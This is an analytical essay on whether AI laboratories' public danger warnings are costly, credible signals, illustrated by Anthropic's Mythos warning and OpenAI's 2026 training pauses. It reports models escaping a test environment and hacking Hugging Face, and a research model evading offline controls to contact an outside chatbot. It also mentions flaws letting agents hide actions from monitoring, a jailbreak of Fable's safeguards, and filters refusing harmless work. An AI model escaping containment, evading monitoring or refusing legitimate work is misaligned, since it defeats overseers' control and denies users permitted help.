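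| Warnings after which the rival accelerates | 44 | 122 |

The subsidy increases the number of warnings by two thirds, but each warning is no better evidence of progress than before. If the rival had kept accelerating after only 43% of warnings, the subsidy would have drawn in enough laboratories with a lead to raise their share of warnings to 52%. Instead, the rival accelerates more often, which keeps enough of these laboratories silent to hold their share at 40%. An analyst who studied only the published warnings would see more of them from the same mix of laboratories, and would miss that the rival was accelerating almost three times as often.

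The figure stays at exactly 40% because the model has a single rival with a known cost of accelerating. Ding shows that if this cost varies, a subsidy makes each warning slightly stronger evidence of progress, but the rival's response still limits the increase.

### Publicity and private warnings

None of the warnings in Ding's model is promotional, because a laboratory can't warn without evidence of danger. But the laboratory's motive still affects whether the warning makes people safer. If its only benefit from warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, it will warn only when that protection outweighs the extra risk from a faster rival. Its willingness to warn is then evidence that the warning reduces the risk of an accident.

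A public warning may not reduce risk, because rivals can respond to it by accelerating. Suppose each warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but a rival that accelerates raises it by 6. With a benefit of 1.2, the rival's response adds an average of 2.6 points, so the warning still reduces the risk slightly. With a benefit of 2.0, the response adds 4.3 points, and the warning makes an accident more likely. A laboratory might still publish the warning for the attention, even if everything in it is true.

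A laboratory might instead warn defenders privately. Suppose a public warning is worth 2.0 to the laboratory and a private one 1.8, perhaps because the private warning reaches fewer defenders. Some laboratories that are ahead would then choose the private warning, and the rival would accelerate after only 10% of public warnings instead of 71%. Laboratories that are ahead would still issue 40% of public warnings. A laboratory that warns publicly may therefore be trying to reach more defenders rather than seeking publicity.

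### Adding buyers

Ding's model fits a warning about software flaws better than one about extinction, because others can check the flaws. It also assumes that a warning doesn't include scores on standard tests. Anthropic published such scores with its Mythos warning, so rivals could learn about its progress directly. Ding acknowledges that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence that laboratories respond to signs of progress elsewhere. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in fluid mathematics, within days of hearing rumors of an outside breakthrough.

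The model also leaves out investors and customers, whom critics accuse laboratories of trying to impress. If they gave the same reward to every laboratory that warned, this would increase the benefit of warning. But they might give a larger reward to a laboratory that is ahead. For example, customers might try its AI model after the warning and buy it only if it is good.

Suppose the basic benefit is 1.2 again, but buyers give another 1.5 to a laboratory that is ahead and nothing to one that isn't. A laboratory that is ahead now gains 2.7 from warning and loses at most 2 if the rival accelerates. Out of the same 1,000 laboratories, 84 that are ahead and 16 others would warn, compared with 41 and 62 without buyers. The total barely changes, but 84% of warnings now come from laboratories that are ahead, and the rival accelerates after every warning.

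*Signaling Long-Term Information Using Short-Term Forecasts* (Zhou, 2025) reports a similar pattern among ordinary companies. Those with better long-term prospects were more likely to issue short-term earnings forecasts. A company that starts forecasting will look suspicious if it later stops, so one that expects bad years has more reason not to start. The decision to forecast predicted performance for up to three years, but the link was weaker in industries where new competitors were more likely to enter. If AI warnings work in the same way, investors would strengthen the link between issuing a warning and being ahead, and rivals would weaken it.

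Ding notes that the pattern could also reverse without buyers, if a laboratory's lead were so large that news of it made the rival give up. Published warnings alone can't show which version is most accurate, because nobody can count the dangerous findings that laboratories didn't disclose. Ding suggests comparing public warnings with confidential test results that laboratories would have to give to an oversight body or an outside evaluator.

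## What a warning costs the company that gives it

Shelving a finished product can be a costly signal that a company believes its warning. But some sacrifices earn a company more than they cost, and it would make those even if it didn't believe the warning.

### When a sacrifice is informative

The economist Michael Spence explained the difference in 1973, using education as his example. Employers can't see which job applicants are able. If able people find studying easier, a degree can separate them from the rest, even if it teaches nothing useful. It has to be long enough that the higher wage doesn't make it worthwhile for less able people, but short enough that it's still worthwhile for able people.

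The same condition applies to a laboratory that says its new model may be dangerous and delays the release for more testing. Suppose being believed is worth $300 million to the laboratory, because hiring becomes easier and officials become friendlier. Each month of delay costs $100 million in lost sales. A laboratory that believes its own warning expects each month of testing to prevent accidents that would have cost it $60 million, so its expected net loss is only $40 million a month.

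| Length of delay | Cost to a laboratory that doesn't believe the warning | Cost to a laboratory that does | Who would delay to gain $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | $200 million | $80 million | Both |
| 4 months | $400 million | $160 million | Only the believer |
| 8 months | $800 million | $320 million | Neither |

Outsiders can tell which laboratory they are dealing with only if the delay lasts between 3 and 7.5 months. This works because the delay costs the two laboratories different amounts. If the extra testing prevented no accidents, both would lose $100 million a month, and outsiders couldn't tell them apart however long the delay lasted. A television campaign about the dangers of AI has much the same weakness, since the airtime costs the same whatever the company believes.

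Outsiders rarely know figures like these, so they have to ask rougher questions. What did the company give up, and could it take it back? Who could check? Would a company that didn't believe the warning have done the same? The order of events also matters, because a company can win praise for announcing a sacrifice and then quietly never make it.

### Four kinds of cost

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described two ways for governments to make their threats believable. A government can sink costs, by spending money it can't recover, or tie its hands, by arranging to suffer later if it backs down. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more by asking when the sender bears the loss and whether its later conduct changes the size of that loss. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applied all four to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. The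 examples below adapt the report's suggestions to a single laboratory.

| Mechanism | When the laboratory pays | Effect of its later conduct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | Publicly promising to test every model before release |
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Building a testing facility |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Committing to years of outside checks on how it uses its chips |
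| Reducible costs | Now | It can recover the cost by keeping its word | Designing models that people can inspect, which makes the promised testing cheaper |

Most real acts combine several of these. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country, where construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Quek adds that a sender may also need to tie its hands if it can stop paying the installments.

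In Quek's experiments, reducible costs made a signal more credible even when they were low, while the other three kinds of cost helped only when they were high. These results concern what persuades people, and a persuasive signal can still be misleading.

### Anthropic's delay of the first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. CSET's report interpreted the delay as a costly signal that Anthropic was willing to lose revenue to avoid encouraging a careless race. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so she had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic.

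Anthropic permanently gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, and it did so before anyone praised it for waiting. But nobody knew in the summer of 2022 how popular chatbots would become, so waiting may have seemed like a small sacrifice. The months after ChatGPT's release are better evidence because the value of a chatbot was obvious by then. Even so, a company needs time to turn a research model into a product, and outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's account of when Claude was ready.

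Some early investors and others who had spoken with Amodei understood that Anthropic would continue to hold back, releasing only models no better than its rivals'. Anthropic published no such promise, and in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as better than competing models on most common tests. A private assurance does little to constrain a company, because outsiders can't establish exactly what it promised.

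### Anthropic's promise to stop

In September 2023, Anthropic publicly promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with their abilities. The promise restricted Anthropic but required little sacrifice at first, because the company would have to stop training or break its word only once its safety measures fell behind.

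The policy had some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with tighter security and stronger filters. But in February 2026 it dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally. According to Time, the revised policy called for a delay only if Anthropic's leaders thought both that the company was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone while competitors pressed ahead.

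A promise ties a company's hands only if breaking it would hurt the company. Critics attacked Anthropic's revision of its 2023 promise, but the company's revenue grew several times over in the following months. A company that didn't believe in the danger could therefore have made the same promise and dropped it when it became inconvenient.

A sincere company could also have made the promise and later changed its mind. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a similar difficulty, the "type shift problem", for a government that wants to reassure its rivals that it won't misuse powerful AI. Leaders are replaced or change their aims, so a signal that was honest when sent may not predict what the government does later. Anthropic's leaders may therefore have been sincere in 2023, but the revision does show that outsiders should give less weight to a promise that the company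 can rewrite by itself.

### Promising to slow down if others do

An offer to pause only if competitors cooperate, like Anthropic's, costs little while they are unlikely to do so. Suppose a six-month pause would cost a laboratory $10 billion if it stopped alone, but only $3 billion if its competitors stopped too, because none of them could overtake it. The laboratory offers to pause if every competitor agrees, and there is a 2% chance that they will. The expected cost of the offer is

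2% × $3 billion = $60 million.

If the offer brings $300 million in goodwill, a laboratory that doesn't believe in the danger should make it. If the chance of agreement were 50%, the expected cost would be $1.5 billion, and the same laboratory would keep quiet. So the offer is evidence of what the laboratory believes only when competitors might accept it.

In September 2026, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) noted that agreement might be difficult. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for "collective action among frontier labs" alongside government measures. Such offers carry some legal risk. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that Altman's support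 for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

A laboratory that offers to stop work if its competitors also stop can make the offer more credible by making that condition easier to meet. It could specify which competitors have to join, what work everyone would stop, and how outsiders would check. Each of these details makes it more likely that the laboratory will have to stop.

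### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work in the summer of 2026 without waiting for its competitors. In July, its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, but other research and training continued.

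OpenAI also introduced monitoring that used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered, so a job running on 1,000 chips would need about 200 more. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company said it would not bill customers for this. The two weeks are a sunk cost because OpenAI had apparently lost them before it announced the pause. The monitoring is an installment cost, since it continues over time, but OpenAI could scale it back later without outsiders noticing.

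The pause also tested an earlier promise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had committed the company to adequate safeguards during the development of any model that reached a "critical" level of danger. On August 7, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, and announced that it would slow the model's development. Keeping a promise when it becomes hard to keep is better evidence of sincerity than making one. But OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the same time, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported, and by September 11 it had launched GPT-6 Astra.

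OpenAI had strong reasons to pause regardless of what it believed about larger dangers. Its models had attacked other companies, and it was preparing for an expected share sale. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the effort legitimate but told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. Even a company that dismissed the risk of human extinction would want to stop its models from attacking other companies. The August pause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI took the break-ins seriously, but much weaker evidence that it believed its warnings of catastrophe.

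The second pause covered more of OpenAI's work. On September 20, a research model found a gap in the controls meant to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot reports that the alarm went off within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of those models with tools. It resumed training on October 1, but permanently abandoned the training already done on the model involved and planned a new run.

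During the pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), so OpenAI could benefit from looking responsible before it knew how long the delay would last. The pause may also have cost less than it seems. Chips that aren't training a model can sometimes serve customers, and according to Siddiqui, demand for Astra had already strained OpenAI's computing capacity so much that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan.

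Outsiders had little way to check what the pauses achieved. OpenAI used the second pause to have teams of AI agents attack its defenses, and it fixed flaws they found. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

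On September 28, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A company that followed this rule would take on extra work for every run. If it also published the documents, outsiders could tell when it continued a run without one.

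Anthropic also paused some of its training, though less publicly. In mid-August it had maintained that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on September 2 that Anthropic had become the second leading laboratory to reveal a temporary pause. The newsletter The Signal adds that Anthropic had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks and restarted most of it with new monitoring. If Anthropic paused mainly to win praise, it was slow to publicize the pause. However, it had also suffered security incidents and, like OpenAI, needed to prevent more.

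### Letting evaluators in

An outside evaluator embedded in a laboratory can check whether it has paused and whether its private assessments match its public warnings. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's, without waiting for competitors to do the same. He called such access "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments".

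Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work. Anthropic can't veto the six evaluators' published conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, including METR. They too can publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

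Hiring an outside evaluator is no longer much of a signal. Anthropic and other companies had already pledged to work with one in a White House accord, so a company with no real concern about safety would probably do it too. The terms are more revealing, because giving up a veto is riskier for a company that has exaggerated its warnings or hidden its problems than for one that has been honest.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic gave up very little, because it can revoke METR's authority at any time. The essay also describes METR as too small for the job and too close to the people it is checking. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons to doubt that METR could restrain Anthropic, but they do less to weaken the arrangement's value as a signal, because dismissing the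 evaluators after a critical report would embarrass the company.

A company is praised for such an arrangement on the day it announces it, but most of the harm to the company comes later, if the evaluators publish something it dislikes. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a mild example. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

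A company trying to impress investors with frightening progress would have had good reason to round up to two. Anthropic chose the less dramatic wording, so this discrepancy counts slightly against the theory that it exaggerates. The discrepancy also shows why redactions matter. Brinsa complains that the public received METR's verdict without most of the evidence, which leaves readers relying on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

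### Lobbying and political money

A law can bind a company more tightly than its own policy, because the company can't repeal the law when it becomes inconvenient. Public support for a binding rule is therefore evidence of sincerity if the rule has a real chance of passing and would cost the company a lot. It is weaker evidence if the rule would hurt competitors more, or would only require what the company already does.

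California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest AI models, was a demanding test of the sincerity of AI companies' warnings. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked legislators to narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and after they amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Anthropic's support came late, once the bill was less burdensome, but a company interested only in avoiding rules could have joined OpenAI in opposing it.

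In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the milder California law that followed. The company already did much of what the law required, so it would have to change little to comply. In *AI #173*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote of the developer duties in Anthropic's June 2026 proposals that "these are not ambitious obligations". Supporting a weak rule can be sensible politics, but almost any laboratory could do it without giving up much.

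Political donations are easier to measure. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation. That was about 0.2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in late 2025, so it was a small expense. The political risk was greater, because the Trump administration was already hostile to the company and Anthropic couldn't take the money back if the donation made it enemies.

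On the other side, Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments to fight strict state AI laws. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation is evidence of his own position and not necessarily the company's. He may also believe that AI is dangerous and that state laws are the wrong remedy. OpenAI has since asked governments to require AI developers to secure their systems. That request is weaker evidence of the company's sincerity than whether it uses money and political favors to get the requirement passed.

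### Can a rich company buy credibility?

A $20 million donation might ruin a startup but would hardly affect a large laboratory. Wealth makes a sacrifice weaker evidence of sincerity whenever the reward for being believed grows with the company and the sacrifice doesn't. Suppose the laboratory in the first example becomes ten times larger, so that a reputation for honesty is worth $3 billion instead of $300 million. A laboratory that didn't believe its own warning could then profit from building a $400 million testing facility, which would previously have cost more than the reputation was worth.

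Delays have less of this weakness. If the larger laboratory also loses ten times as much per month of delay ($1 billion instead of $100 million), a disbeliever would still refuse to wait longer than three months. Outsiders should therefore give more weight to sacrifices of time, or of a share of the company's computing power, than to large sums of money. OpenAI's monitoring is a sacrifice of this kind, because its cost rises with the amount of work it covers.

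Future profits can still outweigh present costs, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. A government that expected AI to give it overwhelming power could act with restraint for years, then stop once it had that power. Likewise, a laboratory that expected to dominate the economy could treat several delayed releases as a modest investment in its reputation. Patell and Guest suggest looking for measures that would make breaking a commitment difficult or impossible, not just expensive.

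### When a sincere company refuses to pay

A laboratory may believe that AI could cause a catastrophe and still keep developing it, because it expects a less careful competitor to take the lead if it stops. Kaplan used a version of this argument to explain revising Anthropic's policy. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a related argument in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). He thought the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly was to defend against other AI, but warned against letting this "become an excuse for recklessness".

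If many sincere companies would refuse to stop alone, a refusal is weak evidence of insincerity. Suppose 20% of companies that believe their warnings would stop on their own, compared with 1% of those that don't believe them. Stopping would then multiply the odds that a company is sincere by 20, while continuing would multiply them by 80/99, which lowers a 50% chance of sincerity only to about 45%.

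An insincere laboratory can also claim that it can't stop alone. Sacrifices that wouldn't help a careless competitor much are more useful evidence, such as letting evaluators publish without a veto or supporting a strict law that binds everyone. Suppose 80% of sincere laboratories would let evaluators publish without a veto, and so would 30% of the others. Refusing would then multiply the odds of sincerity by 20/70, lowering an even chance to 22%. A laboratory that says it can't stop alone should at least be willing to make the sacrifices that let it keep competing.

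## The Claude Mythos warning of 2026

All these tests can be applied to Anthropic's warning about its Claude Mythos model. Outsiders saw a draft before the company published anything, researchers checked the technical claims, and a government order later forced Anthropic to withdraw two models of the same class. The evidence about the company's sincerity is mixed.

### The leaked draft

The public learned about Claude Mythos by accident in late March 2026, when Fortune reported that Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including draft blog posts, in a data store that anyone could search. According to *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026), one draft introduced a new tier of models above Anthropic's existing Opus models, with much higher scores in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Selected customers were already trying Mythos. The leaked material evidently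 also mentioned the danger of misuse, since analysts at the investment bank Stephens said its reference to "cyber capabilities" meant possible attacks.

Anthropic's April 7 statement made the same basic claim as the leaked draft, that the model was both unusually capable and a security risk. Anthropic therefore hadn't invented the risk in response to attention from the leak. But the draft shows only what the company planned to say, and a company that didn't believe its warning would also have needed a draft. If, as reported, Anthropic didn't choose the date of the leak, that date isn't evidence for or against the warning's sincerity.

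The actions of Anthropic and its partners in March are better evidence than the draft. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) counts the software flaws that companies disclosed each month. Disclosures by the companies later named as launch partners nearly doubled in March, when those companies already had the model. They were apparently using it to look for flaws before there was any announcement to support.

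### The announcement of April 7

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model, now called Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic warned that others would soon have similar models and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". It gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations, so they could repair their software first.

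The statement was also an advertisement. It reported that Mythos had the highest scores of any model so far on several coding tests, and it listed the prices participants would pay once their free credits ran out. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page technical report on a model it wasn't releasing to the public. A long report helps outsiders judge the danger, but it also shows investors how good the model is.

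Anthropic made part of its claim checkable. For many unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a description of the flaw. The code reveals nothing about the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can confirm that it matches. A company that had made up its discoveries would risk being caught when it was due to publish the descriptions. The hashes also show that Anthropic knew about each flaw by the date it published the hash.

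### What security companies' shares did

Shares in cybersecurity companies fell after the leak. They rose when Anthropic named two of them as partners, then fell again two days later. The figures below come from Kumaresan, Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk* and CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*.

| Company | March 27, after the leak | After the partner announcement | April 9 |
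|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike (partner) | −7% | +6.2% | −7.5% |
| Palo Alto Networks (partner) | −6% | nearly +5% | −3.9% |
| Zscaler | −6% by late morning | no figure | −11.4% |
| SentinelOne | no figure | no figure | −5.4% |

Investors evidently took the claims seriously, but they couldn't settle on what the claims meant for security companies. A model that finds flaws might replace these companies' products, or it might frighten customers into buying more of them. Stephens called the first fall a possible overreaction because more attacks would increase the need for protection. Being a partner didn't reliably help a company's shares. CrowdStrike, a partner, lost more on April 9 than SentinelOne did, and the fall more than erased its earlier gain.

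These are ordinary price changes, not abnormal returns. The wider market rose on April 9, so the abnormal falls that day were probably larger than the table shows, but Zscaler had also received mixed reviews from analysts. More importantly, investors were reacting to Anthropic's announcement and would have reacted the same way to a false one they believed. The price changes therefore can't show whether the warning was accurate or whether Anthropic believed it.

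### From restricted access to general sale

Anthropic submitted its confidential draft S-1 on June 1. The next day, the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries would get access, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. The company added that releasing Mythos-level capabilities to everyone would require very strong safeguards, and that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had.

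A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). It released Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners.

The two statements look inconsistent, and a critic could reasonably ask what had changed in a week. Part of the answer is that Fable didn't give the public Mythos-level hacking ability, because its filters blocked most cybersecurity requests, including many harmless ones. On June 2, Anthropic had said the hard problem was building safeguards that were both strong and precise, and Fable's were strong but imprecise. The company had also announced in April that it eventually wanted to sell such models widely, so the release was not a change of plan. Even so, the June 2 statement gave readers little reason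 to expect a public launch within days.

Some of Fable's safeguards also protected Anthropic's business. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), one safeguard switched users to a weaker model without notice if they were suspected of distillation, which means training another model on Fable's outputs. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible on June 11.

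### The order of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for every customer.

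The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner, had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. David Sacks said the company had "refused to fix" the jailbreak.

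On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organizations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models important to national security.

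The order reversed Anthropic's incentives. In April, a frightening model might have impressed investors and partners, but in June the company needed officials to believe that Fable was safe. If its warnings had been purely promotional, this would have been a good time to drop them. Anthropic did play down the jailbreak, and it argued that Fable's safeguards made its risks comparable to those of models already on the market. But in the same statement it repeated that someone would probably one day find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. That admission didn't help its case with officials, but it is only moderate evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic had said the same thing at the launch and would have looked dishonest retracting it.

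### Was the warning accurate?

Anthropic had claimed that Mythos was much better than earlier models at exploiting flaws and at finding them, and that severe harm could follow once such abilities spread. There is good evidence for the claim about exploiting flaws.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on hacking puzzles and simulated attacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model had solved before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms,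 so AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation in 3 of 10.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI found that some skeptics had argued the two models were equally good partly because several early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos than the one partners received.

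The second claim is harder to assess. Epoch AI found that 21 large organizations disclosed 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But companies were also spending much more on looking for flaws, partly with Anthropic's free credits, and older models might have found many of the same ones with similar funding. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already run several AI tools on their code. Mythos found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that at Palo Alto Networks, which used Mythos and two other models, about 30% of the findings were false alarms at first.

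Mosk tried to isolate the effect of access to Mythos by comparing 13 companies in the program (the launch partners, Anthropic itself and IBM, which joined in May) with 267 Chinese companies from October 2025 to September 2026. The Chinese companies make many similar products, and none could join later because Anthropic had barred them from its models since September 2025. Relative to them, disclosures at the 13 companies rose by about 120%, or 36 more flaws per company each month. Disclosures of the potentially most damaging flaws rose by even more. As a check, Mosk repeated the analysis with a false start date a year earlier and found no effect, as expected.

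The size of the effect depends on the comparison. The increase was about 40% when measured against 26 large companies from outside China, and only until May. Flaws that companies found themselves are the most direct evidence that Mythos was responsible, but Mosk could attribute only a third of the rise to them. Outside researchers, who didn't have the model, reported about three times as many flaws as before. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the model's quality from that of the credits that came with it. Mythos probably helped partners find many more flaws, but the 120% figure doesn't measure how much better it was than other models.

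Mosk also found that attackers were exploiting a smaller share of the partners' disclosed flaws within a month. That share, 1.4% before the launch, fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese companies. It fell because the partners disclosed more flaws, while the number exploited didn't change. Suppose a company discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them. If it then discloses another 1,200 that attackers never use, the share falls from 1.4% to 0.6%. The finding is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but weaker evidence that the program stopped attacks.

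Finding flaws protects users only if someone fixes them. On May 22, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that progress now depended on how quickly people could check, disclose and patch them. Mosk notes that companies had not yet disclosed most of these flaws. The study found no slowdown in repairs, but its figures covered only flaws that companies had fixed and disclosed, so a growing backlog might not have appeared in them. Such a backlog would limit what the program achieved, but it wouldn't undermine the warning, because known but unrepaired flaws are part of what makes a model like Mythos dangerous.

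Nobody has properly tested the third claim, that severe harm could follow. Anthropic predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, a period that began only in December. Even a year without severe harm could mean either that Anthropic had exaggerated or that defenders had heeded the warning.

### What the warning cost Anthropic

The credits were worth up to $100 million at Anthropic's prices, but providing them presumably cost the company less. They also let large customers try a model that would later cost them $125 per million output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces), five times the price of Opus. Anthropic's $4 million in donations to open-source groups was a plain expense. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* that Anthropic projected $10.9 billion in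 revenue for the second quarter. Even at full price, the credits and donations together came to about 1% of that.

Keeping the model off general sale for nine weeks probably cost more. Anthropic hasn't published an estimate, but at the projected rate, its revenue over nine weeks would be about $7.5 billion. If selling Mythos to everyone would have added 10%, the company gave up roughly $750 million. The true figure could be much lower, because an expensive model may attract few buyers, and Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to serve many more.

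In May, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which gave the investors about 6.7% of the company. At a valuation 1% lower, they would have received about 6.8%, and the existing shareholders would have given up shares worth roughly another $650 million. The warning would therefore have offset $750 million in lost sales if it raised the valuation by a little over 1%. Nobody knows whether the warning raised the valuation at all. Webull suggested that the timing might be "no accident" with a share sale expected, and Altman had called the announcement marketing, but Anthropic's fast revenue growth could also have raised the valuation. The company also gained closer relations with some of the world's largest buyers of software. It may have lost something to rivals that sped up their work in response, as in Ding's model, but nobody has measured that loss.

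Fable's safeguards required customers to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and the filters regularly refused legitimate work. Mowshowitz lists data retention among several reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, alongside disappointing Opus models and stronger competition from OpenAI. A company that wanted only publicity could have announced safeguards that customers barely noticed. These restrictions are better evidence of sincerity than the credits because they continued after the headlines had faded, and Anthropic could predict before the launch that they would annoy paying customers.

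The cost of the June order is also uncertain. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $50 billion by the start of the month, or about $2.5 billion over the 18 days without Fable. If a tenth of that had depended on the withdrawn models, the loss would have been $250 million. It was probably smaller, since Fable had been on sale for only three days and customers could still use Opus. *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, left its prediction for Anthropic's revenue in May 2027 unchanged at $93 billion a year. It lowered its estimate of the chance of a share sale by that date from 88% to 78%, but its forecasts mostly recovered once the government lifted the order.

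### Could Anthropic have foreseen the order?

A cost is evidence of what a company believes only if the company expected it when it acted. If Anthropic had no idea in April that its warning could lead to a ban, the ban isn't evidence of whether the warning was sincere, however much money Anthropic lost.

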